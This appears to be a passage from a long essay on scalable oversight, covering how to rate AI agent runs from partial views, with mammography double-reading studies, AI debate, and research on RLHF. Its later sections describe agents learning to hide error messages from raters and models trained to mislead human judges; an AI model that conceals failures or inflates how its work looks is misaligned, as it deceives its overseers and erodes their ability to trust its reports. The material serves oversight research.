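Shen and colleagues replaced the annotator's opinion with an experiment. They restarted an agent from different points in a failed run and counted how often it went on to succeed. If h_t is everything that happened up to step t, the quantity they estimate is

V(h_t) = probability of success when the agent continues from h_t with its remaining steps.

The drop at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of fresh attempts, 55% of attempts that restart just before step 20, and 10% of those that restart just after it. Step 20 then accounts for 45 of the 60 percentage points lost during the run. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step.

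To restart an agent, the researchers repeated its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment and checked that every result matched. They then gave the agent its own history and let it continue. They did this for 47 failed runs by an open-weight coding agent, averaging 331 continuations per run, and compared the results with the steps that AI judges and annotators had marked as the first mistake.

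| Who marked the mistake | Answers | Named the decisive step | Marked a step after the run was almost certainly lost | Tested marks with no drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI judges | 188 | 7 | 43 | 107 of 162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, working from the annotator's pages | 30 | 1 | 7 | 9 of 12 |
| One person | 30 | 2 | 10 | 5 of 10 |

The decisive step was often unremarkable. In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a file search led it to the wrong part of the program. The judges were more likely to mark the moment when the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full or acted on it.

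These figures probably make the labels look worse than they are, because the decisive step is hard to measure. When the researchers simulated their procedure repeatedly, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so no single step caused most of the failure. With 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, the procedure would miss a real drop from 30% to 20% about a third of the time. Even so, a judge who always named the true decisive step would have matched the measured one far more often than 7 times in 188.

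The two standards also measure different things. If an agent makes the same mistake at step 10 in every attempt, its chance of success before step 10 already reflects that mistake, so the measured drop there is zero. An annotator would still be right to call it a mistake. Similarly, sending an email without permission might not affect the task's outcome. Re-running is therefore much less suitable for finding breaches of instructions than for helping a developer decide when to abandon a run. In Shen's tests, restarting at points chosen from the measurements succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing.

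Restarting an agent's run isn't always possible either. The researchers could exactly reproduce only about three-quarters of the runs they tried. They also studied only 21 of the 150 tasks, those on which the agent had succeeded in two to six of its eight attempts. An agent that has just negotiated with a customer would be even harder to restart.

### The full transcript is also a view

Even a full review of the transcript can miss a fault, because a complete transcript can leave out something that matters, as in the earlier example of the flight that the agent never booked. If evaluators use that review as the reference standard, they will count a run with such a fault as sound, and any rater who flags it will appear to have raised a false alarm.

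Screening programmes reduce this problem by waiting. The 16% of cancers in the Nijmegen review that did not show on X-rays still count as cancers, because doctors eventually found them in another way. For agents, bug reports, reversed code changes and customer complaints could similarly reveal faults later. This evidence is also incomplete, since users don't notice every fault, but it doesn't depend on what the transcript recorded.

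### Correcting partial reviews with full ones

Full reviews are often too expensive to do for every run. An evaluator can instead review many runs from excerpts and use a small random sample of full reviews to correct the result. Suppose raters flag 6% of 1,000 runs from excerpts. In a further 100 randomly chosen runs, they flag 5% from excerpts, and full reviews find that 11% are faulty. The excerpts gave a figure six points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is

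6% + (11% − 5%) = 12%.

If the full reviews confirmed all five flags, the two verdicts differ in six of the 100 runs, and the average difference has a variance of 0.06 × 0.94/100 = 0.00056. The excerpt result for the 1,000 runs adds 0.06 × 0.94/1,000 = 0.00006. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 0.025 or 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 7% to 17%.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
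|---|---|---|
| 1,000 excerpt reviews alone | 6% | 0.8 points |
| 100 full reviews alone | 11% | 3.1 points |
| Excerpt reviews corrected by full ones | 12% | 2.5 points |

The estimate from the excerpt reviews alone looks the most precise but is probably far too low. Correcting it improves only slightly on the full reviews alone. About 160 full reviews would give the same precision without any excerpts. If an excerpt review means reading four windows and a full review means reading 40, those 160 reviews would take 6,400 window readings, while the combined method takes 8,400. The correction therefore makes most sense when the partial reviews take almost no effort, for example because an AI model does them, or when someone has already done them for another purpose. Statisticians have developed a general form of it, *prediction-powered inference*, for cases where a model supplies the verdicts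 that need correcting.

The gain also depends on how closely the two kinds of review agree. If two of the five excerpt flags in the sample had been false alarms, the verdicts would have differed in ten runs instead of six. The estimate would still be 12%, but its standard error would rise to 3.2 points, slightly higher than if the evaluator had ignored the excerpts. In that case the evaluator can give the excerpts less weight.

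The sample for full review has to be random. Evaluators might prefer to review only the runs that raters flagged from the excerpts, since those are most likely to be faulty. But if 120 of the 1,000 runs are faulty and raters flag 60 of them, full reviews of the flagged runs will confirm those 60 and miss the other 60, so the raters will seem to have caught every fault when they caught half. The FDA lists this problem as *verification bias*, which can arise when an analysis includes only cases whose true status has been checked.

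### Agreement with pooled human labels

Developers often test an AI rater by comparing it with a pooled label, such as the average or median of several people's ratings. They may then compare this agreement with how well the people agreed with each other. This gives the AI an unfair advantage because individual quirks partly cancel out in a pooled label, making it easier to agree with than any one person's ratings.

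Suppose each person's rating is the true quality of a run plus an independent error, and that quality and error have the same variance. The correlation between two people's ratings is then 0.50. An AI with errors of the same size would have a correlation of 0.67 with the average of nine people, so it would seem better than a person when it is only as good. Even if its errors had twice the variance, the correlation would still be 0.55. A fair comparison is with one person's correlation with the average of the other eight, which would also be 0.67.

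*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model Mistral Large scored 0.28 against the students' median rating, while the students scored only 0.23 against each other. But when each student was compared with the median of the other eight, the students scored 0.40 on average, so the model's apparent advantage disappeared. With so few pieces of code, the difference in the students' favour was not statistically significant.

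Looking only at items people disagree on can create a similar illusion. On the code summaries that divided human raters most, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the pooled label much better than the raters agreed with each other. He and colleagues then put a person in the AI's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested, and this person also seemed to have a large advantage. Choosing items because certain raters disagreed on them guarantees that those raters agree poorly on them, so almost anyone else will look good by comparison. The newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the older ones.

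Even a fair comparison with human raters doesn't help if the people and the AI judged from the same excerpts. When a fault lies outside those excerpts, the pooled label will probably be wrong, and the AI will be marked correct for making the same mistake. In the sample of 100 runs above, an AI that agreed with every excerpt verdict would have missed six of the 11 faulty runs.

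## Combining verdicts from raters who saw different parts

If every rater reads the same excerpts, all of them will miss any fault elsewhere in the run. Giving raters different excerpts covers more of the run, but they will disagree more often, sometimes because only one rater's excerpts contained a fault. The evaluator needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Common choices are to flag a run if any rater flags it, to flag it only if all of them do, to average their scores, or to send disagreements to a third rater.

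### A fault that may show in either of two views

Suppose each of two views shows a fault with probability 0.6, independently of the other. A rater flags a visible fault 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound runs. The evaluator has two raters, who can read the same view or different views. If they disagree, a third rater can examine the step that one of them flagged. This rater upholds 90% of correct flags and 20% of false alarms.

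| Rule | Faults detected, both raters on one view | Faults detected, one rater on each view | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either rater does | 58% | 73% | 19% |
| Flag only if both do | 38% | 23% | 1% |
| Third rater settles disagreements | 56% | 68% | 5% |

Suppose each view independently shows 60% of faults, and each rater independently catches 80% of the faults in their view and wrongly flags 10% of sound runs. Under the any-flag rule, which flags a run if any rater does, two raters on the same view detect 0.6 × (1 − 0.2²) = 58% of faults. Two raters on different views each detect 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so together they detect 1 − 0.52² = 73%. Both designs flag 1 − 0.9² = 19% of sound runs. Adding raters to the same view cannot raise detection above 60%, because the other 40% of faults don't show there, but it does add false alarms, and ten raters would flag 65% of sound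 runs.

These figures count a fault as detected only if a rater points to it. A rater can also flag a faulty run for the wrong reason. Counting those flags would raise the 58% to 65% and the 73% to 77%, and with enough raters on a single view the figure would approach 100%. It therefore makes sense to ask raters where the fault is.

If both raters have to flag the run, giving them different views makes detection worse, because the fault has to show in both views. Requiring both flags suits faults that would be visible almost anywhere, such as a report in the wrong language, especially when acting on a false alarm would do a lot of damage.

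A third rater removes most of the false alarms and keeps most of the detections, but only if they can see what the first rater flagged. If three raters had different views of the output and the majority decided, a fault visible in only one of them would be outvoted two to one, even though the other two raters saw nothing that contradicted it.

### A quality spread over the whole output

Averaging can hide a serious fault in one window, such as the deleted database. If three raters give their windows 5 out of 5 and the fourth, who sees the deletion, gives 1, the average is 4, the same as for a run with four good windows that each score 4.

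Averaging works well for qualities like readability, which vary from window to window. Suppose that 10% of the windows in a well-written program look untidy, compared with 30% in a poorly written one, and that 20 raters each read one random window. Flagging a program when any window looks untidy would flag nearly all the poor programs but also 88% of the good ones. Requiring at least four untidy windows, which amounts to averaging the yes-or-no verdicts, would flag 89% of the poor programs and only 13% of the good ones.

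An evaluator who cares about both general quality and serious faults can ask raters two questions. Raters could score the general quality of their window and separately report any serious fault they see. The evaluator would then average the quality scores but count a fault even if only one rater reports it.

### When raters miss the same faults

In the two-view example, two raters on one view detect 58% of faults instead of 73% because the same 40% are invisible to both.

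Real readers of mammograms show a similar pattern, missing many of the same cancers. In *Screening mammography* (2018), von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues studied 54,808 women in Denmark, 578 of whom had breast cancer. The first reader flagged 65.6% of the cancers and the second 61.6%. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have flagged 87%. The published counts imply that the true figure was about 74% or 75%.

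Raters can also miss the same faults, as two copies of one AI model might. Suppose both raters in the example miss the same 20% of visible faults. If they see the same view, the second rater adds nothing and the pair detects 48% of faults. If they see different views, the pair detects 67%, so different views help even when the raters have identical weaknesses. The raters may also raise false alarms on the same runs, in which case the any-flag rule would flag fewer than 19% of sound runs.

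Shared errors limit averaging in much the same way. If the errors of n raters are equally large and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten raters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of raters can be worth more than two.

Combining raters with different weaknesses can help even when they all see the same material. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 15,356 women and together found 115 cancers. The two radiologists found 105. The researchers estimated that one average radiologist and the AI would have found 111, though the difference was not statistically significant. The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists missed, but missed 13 that at least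 one of them found, including four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. The total of 115 leaves out any cancers that all three missed, so these figures overstate the share of cancers that each combination of readers would find.

### Two readers for each mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) describes a Dutch programme that used the any-flag rule for 99,013 screenings. Neither radiologist knew the other's verdict.

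| | First reader alone | Either reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| Women without cancer recalled | 2,312 | 2,842 |

The second reader found 82 more cancers and raised 530 more false alarms, or about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader. The higher rate is understandable because the second reader could add only cases that the first had cleared, and those tend to be less obvious. The radiologists knew that someone else would read each image, so a radiologist working alone might do better or worse than these first readers.

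Discussing disagreements can reduce false alarms. In the Danish data, the first reader wrongly flagged 2.85% of the women screened and the second 2.36%. After discussing their disagreements, sometimes with a third reader, they wrongly flagged 2.35% and found more cancers than either reader had alone. But in these discussions the readers also dismissed between 9 and 18 women whom one of them had correctly flagged.

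A dismissed flag may still be some evidence of a fault. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies in which women who were flagged but then cleared after discussion were more likely to develop cancer before the next screening than women whom both readers had passed. An evaluator of agent runs could set aside some time to review runs with dismissed flags in full.

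Sometimes the choice of rule hardly matters. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) applied several rules to the same 106,093 mammograms.

| Readers and rule | Cancers detected | Women referred for tests |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 63.9% | 1.24% |
| Two radiologists, who discuss disagreements | 68.6% | 1.36% |
| Two radiologists, any flag | 68.8% | 1.39% |
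| One radiologist and two radiographers, any flag | 75.2% | 1.96% |

Discussion cancelled only 25 referrals, one of which would have found a cancer. Adding the radiographers, who normally take the pictures, found many more cancers than adding a second radiologist. Part of this gain came from referring more women, so it doesn't prove that radiographers notice different things. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, which may have made disagreements rarer, although they tried not to look before deciding.

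### Second readers who see the first verdict

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's verdict with those who could not, across about 1.1 million screenings in England. The verdict was hidden in 34% of them. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had recalled her, the second agreed 74.7% of the time when the verdict was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had passed her, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Seeing a recall seems to have made the second reader more likely to recall the woman too, but seeing a pass had no measurable effect.

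The extra agreement matters because the English centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a group. If the second reader goes along with the first reader's doubtful recall, most centres skip that check. Among recalled women, 22.1% had cancer when the first reader's verdict was hidden from the second reader and 20.6% when it was visible. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ.

Hiding the verdict may not explain the whole difference. First readers, who have no earlier verdict to copy, also recalled fewer women at centres that hid their verdict from the second reader, so those centres probably differed in other ways.

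Hiding the verdict seems to matter more when nobody settles disagreements. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study of this kind. Screening detected 83% of cancers when verdicts were hidden and 76% when they were visible, but hiding them also led to more biopsies on women without cancer.

The first verdict's influence also depends on who gave it. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), second readers in Scotland could look at the first verdict. They agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did. Pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, but the study had only 11 readers and did not count cancers that appeared between screenings.

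Using fresh copies of an AI model as raters can hide earlier verdicts from them, as well as other views. People who settle disagreements may still need to see the earlier raters' reasons, because they might not find the disputed step without them.

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

Giving every case two readers takes a lot of time. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that tested whether AI could help decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists saw only after reading the images without the marks. In the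 comparison group, two radiologists read every woman's images without AI. In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
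| Healthy women passed (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, the AI procedure reduced the number of readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345.

The difference in the number of cancers found between screenings could easily be due to chance. But the result makes it unlikely that the AI procedure raised that number by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening, some of which may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

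The trial tested the whole procedure, so it cannot show how much the risk scores, the marks and the choice between one and two radiologists each contributed. In particular, it doesn't show that one radiologist without AI would have done as well as two.

An evaluator could use an AI judge in the same way, sending suspicious agent runs to two raters and the rest to one. But the Swedish software analysed the same images that the radiologists read. An AI judge that scored runs from their closing reports would probably give a low risk score to a run with a convincing false report, so that run would get only one rater. The evaluator could measure how often this happens by sending a random share of the low-scoring runs to a second rater.

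### Facts that only one rater knows

When a parcel's weight units differ between two parts of an output and a different rater reads each part, neither rater can see the mismatch. No rule for combining their verdicts can find it, so someone has to combine what the raters saw.

Psychologists call a similar problem in group decisions a *hidden profile*. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, more than four in five groups chose the candidate the researchers had designed to be the best. In other groups, everyone read about that candidate's weaknesses, but each member read about only some of the strengths. These groups still had all the facts between them, yet fewer than a quarter chose the best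 candidate.

One reason is that a fact known to everyone has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group has a 76% chance of hearing a fact they all know, but only a 30% chance of hearing one that a single member knows. People also tend to argue for the choice they favoured before the discussion, and most members of these groups had favoured the wrong candidate.

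If four raters of an agent run have all read the agent's confident closing report, and each has also read a different window of the run, they are likely to spend much of their discussion on the report. The rater who noticed something odd in window 17 may decide that it can't have mattered.

It is therefore better for each rater to write down a verdict, the reasons for it and the main facts in their window before the discussion starts. Another person or an AI model can then compare the notes and might see that the two weights have different units, if the raters noted them. The written verdicts also let the evaluator try several combination rules on the same data, as Duijm and colleagues did, and check whether the discussion led a rater to drop a correct flag.

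Judges can abandon correct answers during discussion even when they all have the same material. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of three to seven judges on questions about little-known technologies. In panels of similar AI judges, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had reported more confidence in it. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Among people, the most accurate method was a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before they read the arguments to 65.3%. No method significantly improved the accuracy of the AI panels.

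### Judging a book from summaries of its parts

Another way to judge something too long to read is to divide it into parts and combine the work done on each. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels this way. They split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at every level.

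Splitting book summarisation into smaller tasks saved a lot of time. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. But people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given for that step. Above the lowest level, this text was a set of earlier summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from one of them could get full marks.

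In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater who checked the next summary against this one would not have caught the error.

A typical book went through four rounds of summarising. If each round preserved an important fact 95% of the time, the fact would reach the final summary intact only 81% of the time. Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries of their parts. People who had read the book gave a score of 6 out of 7 to only a little over 5% of the best model's book summaries, and on average the model's summaries were much worse than human ones. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes at each step, but those mistakes could still carry into later summaries.

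Some themes can also disappear without anyone making an obvious mistake. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds slowly through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. An agent's gradual drift from the user's instructions might be equally hard to notice from summaries of its windows.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting people consult the original text when a summary is confusing or contradictory. This would not have helped with the marriage proposal if the later summaries seemed to make sense.

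### Debate over a text the judge cannot read

In AI debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers and choose excerpts to support them. The judge sees the arguments and excerpts but cannot read the whole text. If one advocate leaves out an inconvenient passage, the other can quote it. In the parcel example, an advocate who thought the run was faulty could show the judge both weights side by side, whereas four randomly chosen windows would almost never include both.

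A small part of a text can be enough to judge claims if it is the relevant part. Kumar and colleagues found that an AI judge got almost all the benefit of the source from about a tenth of it, the part nearest the claims in question.

Researchers tested debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In early experiments, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people play the advocates. Judges answered 84% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 74% after a *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many mistakes after consultancies happened because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence.

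In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI advocates debate before human and AI judges. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without help. AI judges reached 76% and 48%.

These results may apply poorly to judges who can read the text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, point out that most of the evidence for debate comes from judges who were denied the source, which they consider an artificial barrier. When judges have the source, debate can do worse than asking them for an answer directly. But a rater with time to read only a tenth of an agent's run really can't read the rest, so the experiments on QuALITY seem more relevant here than they would be for a short output.

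Later studies have mostly tested judges who lack knowledge or ability, with mixed results. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it was about 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research from 2025 that compared debate with three other oversight games. For a given gap in ability, debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the model under review became stronger.

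In Jiang and colleagues' method, the two AI advocates look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either can adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. If the advocates agree, though, the judge will usually accept their answer, so the result depends mainly on the advocates. Two advocates with the same blind spot could agree on a wrong answer. The method also assumes that neither is trying to deceive the judge.

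Even accurate excerpts can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can ensure that each report is true and still let an advocate choose what else the judge learns. An opponent can correct this only by finding the missing evidence and having enough space to present it, which is harder when the evidence is many small details spread across a long run. The evaluator could also let the judge see a few randomly chosen parts of the run, so that the advocates do not control everything the judge sees.

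## When the AI is trained on verdicts from partial views

An AI model that learns from raters' verdicts changes in response to them, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned approval. If a faulty run looks slightly better to raters than a sound one, training will favour the faulty one. This is the most important difference from radiology, where a tumour does not change in response to how well radiologists can see it.

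Training on raters' verdicts can also make the results of a rater study out of date. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 runs are faulty and raters can see the fault in 14 of them, a detection rate of 70%. If developers train the agent on these verdicts until the 14 visible faults disappear, the agent improves to six faulty runs in 100, but the raters' detection rate falls to zero. If the hidden faults help the agent look good, training will also make them more common.

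### Rewarding what the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that includes learning from pairs of short clips. In their model, the rater sees a view of a run and forms a belief about what happened, which is a set of probabilities over all possible runs. The rater then values the run at its expected value under that belief:

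apparent value = sum over possible runs of (probability given the view × true value).

A rater comparing two runs usually prefers the one with the higher apparent value. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so with enough comparisons it learns the apparent values as if they were the true ones. The agent then learns to maximise average apparent value.

Raters overestimate a run if its apparent value is higher than its true value, and underestimate it if its apparent value is lower. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to some reference agent:

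| | Change in the raters' errors | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| *Deceptive inflation* | Raters overestimate the agent's runs by more, on average | The average apparent value is higher |
| *Overjustification* | Raters underestimate the agent's runs by less, on average | The average true value is lower |

Overjustification makes raters better informed but the AI's work less useful. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting telling an adviser the details of last week's work. The student could explain the work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. The adviser learns more about the work, but the student gets less useful advice.

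They prove that if one agent looks best but is not truly best, and another is truly best but does not look best, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons.

The proof is short. For any run, the overestimate minus the underestimate equals the apparent value minus the true value, because one of the two errors is always zero. The same holds for averages over many runs:

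E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J,

where E⁺ and E⁻ are the average overestimate and underestimate, J_obs is the average apparent value and J is the average true value. Compared with the truly best agent, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must be larger too, so either E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. Since J_obs is higher, a higher E⁺ is deceptive inflation. Since J is lower, a lower E⁻ is overjustification.

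The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't predict how large the errors will be. It holds even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### Hidden errors and needless logs

Lang and colleagues work through two small examples. In one, an agent has installed a graphics driver and must decide whether to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on a graphics card. A successful installation earns 10 points and a failed one loses 5. The agent can also add a standard command that discards error messages, so a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure loses 6 points, because the user dislikes the concealment. Stopping without trying earns 0 points and leaves the same log as a hidden failure.

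In the table's first case, the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. In the second, the installation works 10% of the time, and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

| Agent's choice | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | **2.5** | 2.5 | −3.5 | **−3.5** |
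| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | **3.5** | −4.4 | −3.9 |
| Stop | 0 | −3.0 | **0** | −5.4 |

In case 1, the agent should log its errors but learns to hide them, because a hidden failure appears to lower its score by 3 points (50% of 6) and a logged one lowers it by 5. This deceptive inflation can happen even with a suspicious rater, because hiding errors gives the agent a higher score as long as the rater's suspicion is below five-sixths (about 83%).

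In case 2, the agent should stop, but the suspicious rater would take the silence as a sign of a hidden failure. In an example of overjustification, the agent instead attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, because the error message at least proves that it hid nothing. A more trusting rater wouldn't solve the problem. Stopping never looks better than a hidden attempt, which leaves the same log if it fails and sometimes succeeds visibly.

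In the other example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, and the installation works half the time. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as stopping after Python. The agent can also produce a detailed log, but the user would rather not read it, so success then earns only 4 points.

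| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value if the rater is 90% sure that silence means success | Apparent value if the rater is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | **2.0** | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| Stop | 0 | **4.5** | 0.5 |

The agent does nothing and gets credit for an installation when the rater is trusting, but produces a detailed log that nobody wants when the rater is suspicious. It switches between the two when the rater is 30% sure that an installation took place. The default installation is the best choice, but it never looks best to the rater, whatever the rater believes. It looks the same as doing nothing when it succeeds, and it leaves an error message when it fails.

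The formal definitions are broader than their names suggest. Even though the agent that does nothing for a trusting rater provides no extra evidence, it also counts as overjustifying, because the rater slightly underestimates the default installation and does not underestimate stopping.

When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the verdicts of simulated raters, the agents switched behaviour where the calculations predicted. The results matched the calculations in every CUDA setting tested and in all but four of the NumPy settings.

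A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would be right on average. In case 1, once the agent always hides its errors, there is a failure behind every log that doesn't mention CUDA. If the rater learned this, hiding errors would no longer improve the agent's ratings, so it makes sense to tell raters what recent checks have found behind logs like the ones they are reading. This would not be enough in case 2, where no fixed level of suspicion leads to the right behaviour.

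### Working backwards from the rater's belief

If developers knew what raters believed, they could try to work out the true values from the verdicts. In case 1, for example, they could treat the low score for a silent log as evidence about hidden failures, and weight that evidence in proportion to the rater's suspicion.

Lang and colleagues prove that this can leave an *ambiguity*. Some changes to the true values leave the rater's average for every view the same, so no number of verdicts can detect them. The ambiguity is the set of these changes, ker B ∩ im Γ. The matrix B converts the values of runs into the rater's values for views, and its kernel, ker B, contains the changes it maps to zero. The matrix Γ adds up the values of the states in a run, and im Γ contains the changes that such sums can produce.

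In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent arranged to discard errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. If we added 100 points to the value of a success with errors discarded and subtracted 100 from the value of a success without errors discarded, every verdict would stay the same. A system that learned the changed values would always discard errors.

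The NumPy example does not have this ambiguity. We can work out the value of stopping after Python from other logs, because the same states appear in runs that the rater can identify. We can then work out the value of a silent success from the verdict on the silent log.

The researchers compared ordinary RLHF with a version that took the rater's belief into account, using the two CUDA cases and the two NumPy raters above. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of the four, and the other version found it in three. It failed in case 1, where the ambiguity remained. The ambiguity also remained in case 2, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. The theory explains the other two successes, which were both in the NumPy example. Both used a simulated rater whose belief the program knew exactly.

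If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned values. If there is ambiguity, accounting for the belief can even lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF, as another of their examples shows.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a rater's belief as a list of features, each present to some degree, and a verdict as a weighted sum of them. This doesn't require raters to assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, which real raters don't do. Suppose a rater cares whether the tests pass and whether the agent deleted the user's files. After one view, the rater is sure that the tests pass and the files are safe, and gives a score of 5. After another, the rater is sure that the tests pass but thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent deleted files, and gives a score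 of 1. The weights must then be 5 for passing and −8 for a deletion, so a run that passes its tests and certainly deletes files should get −3, even if no rater has clearly seen such a run.

This works only if raters' beliefs vary enough between views. If no view ever raised a suspicion of deletion, the weight raters give to deletion would remain unknown. Extra assumptions can help. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the rater cannot see depth. The verdicts alone leave an ambiguity, but it disappears if the developer can assume that the rater doesn't care how the scene is oriented. A miss to the side, which the rater can sometimes identify, then counts the same as a miss in depth.

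Developers would still need to know what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest building a model of those beliefs from a large AI model, but their work is purely theoretical. It might be simpler to start by asking raters to submit each verdict with a note on what they think happened, though they may leave out assumptions they don't notice making.

### Experiments on trained persuasion

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training an AI on verdicts from partial views makes real people worse at judging its work. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote short programs. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

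The rewards came from substitutes for human raters. For reading, one version used a model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and another used a general model that predicted which chatbot replies people prefer. For programming, a program was rewarded if it passed the two easiest of its tests, out of an average of 34. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests.

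Then 35 people judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. They had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the reading group could see the full passages but didn't have enough time to read them.

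| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

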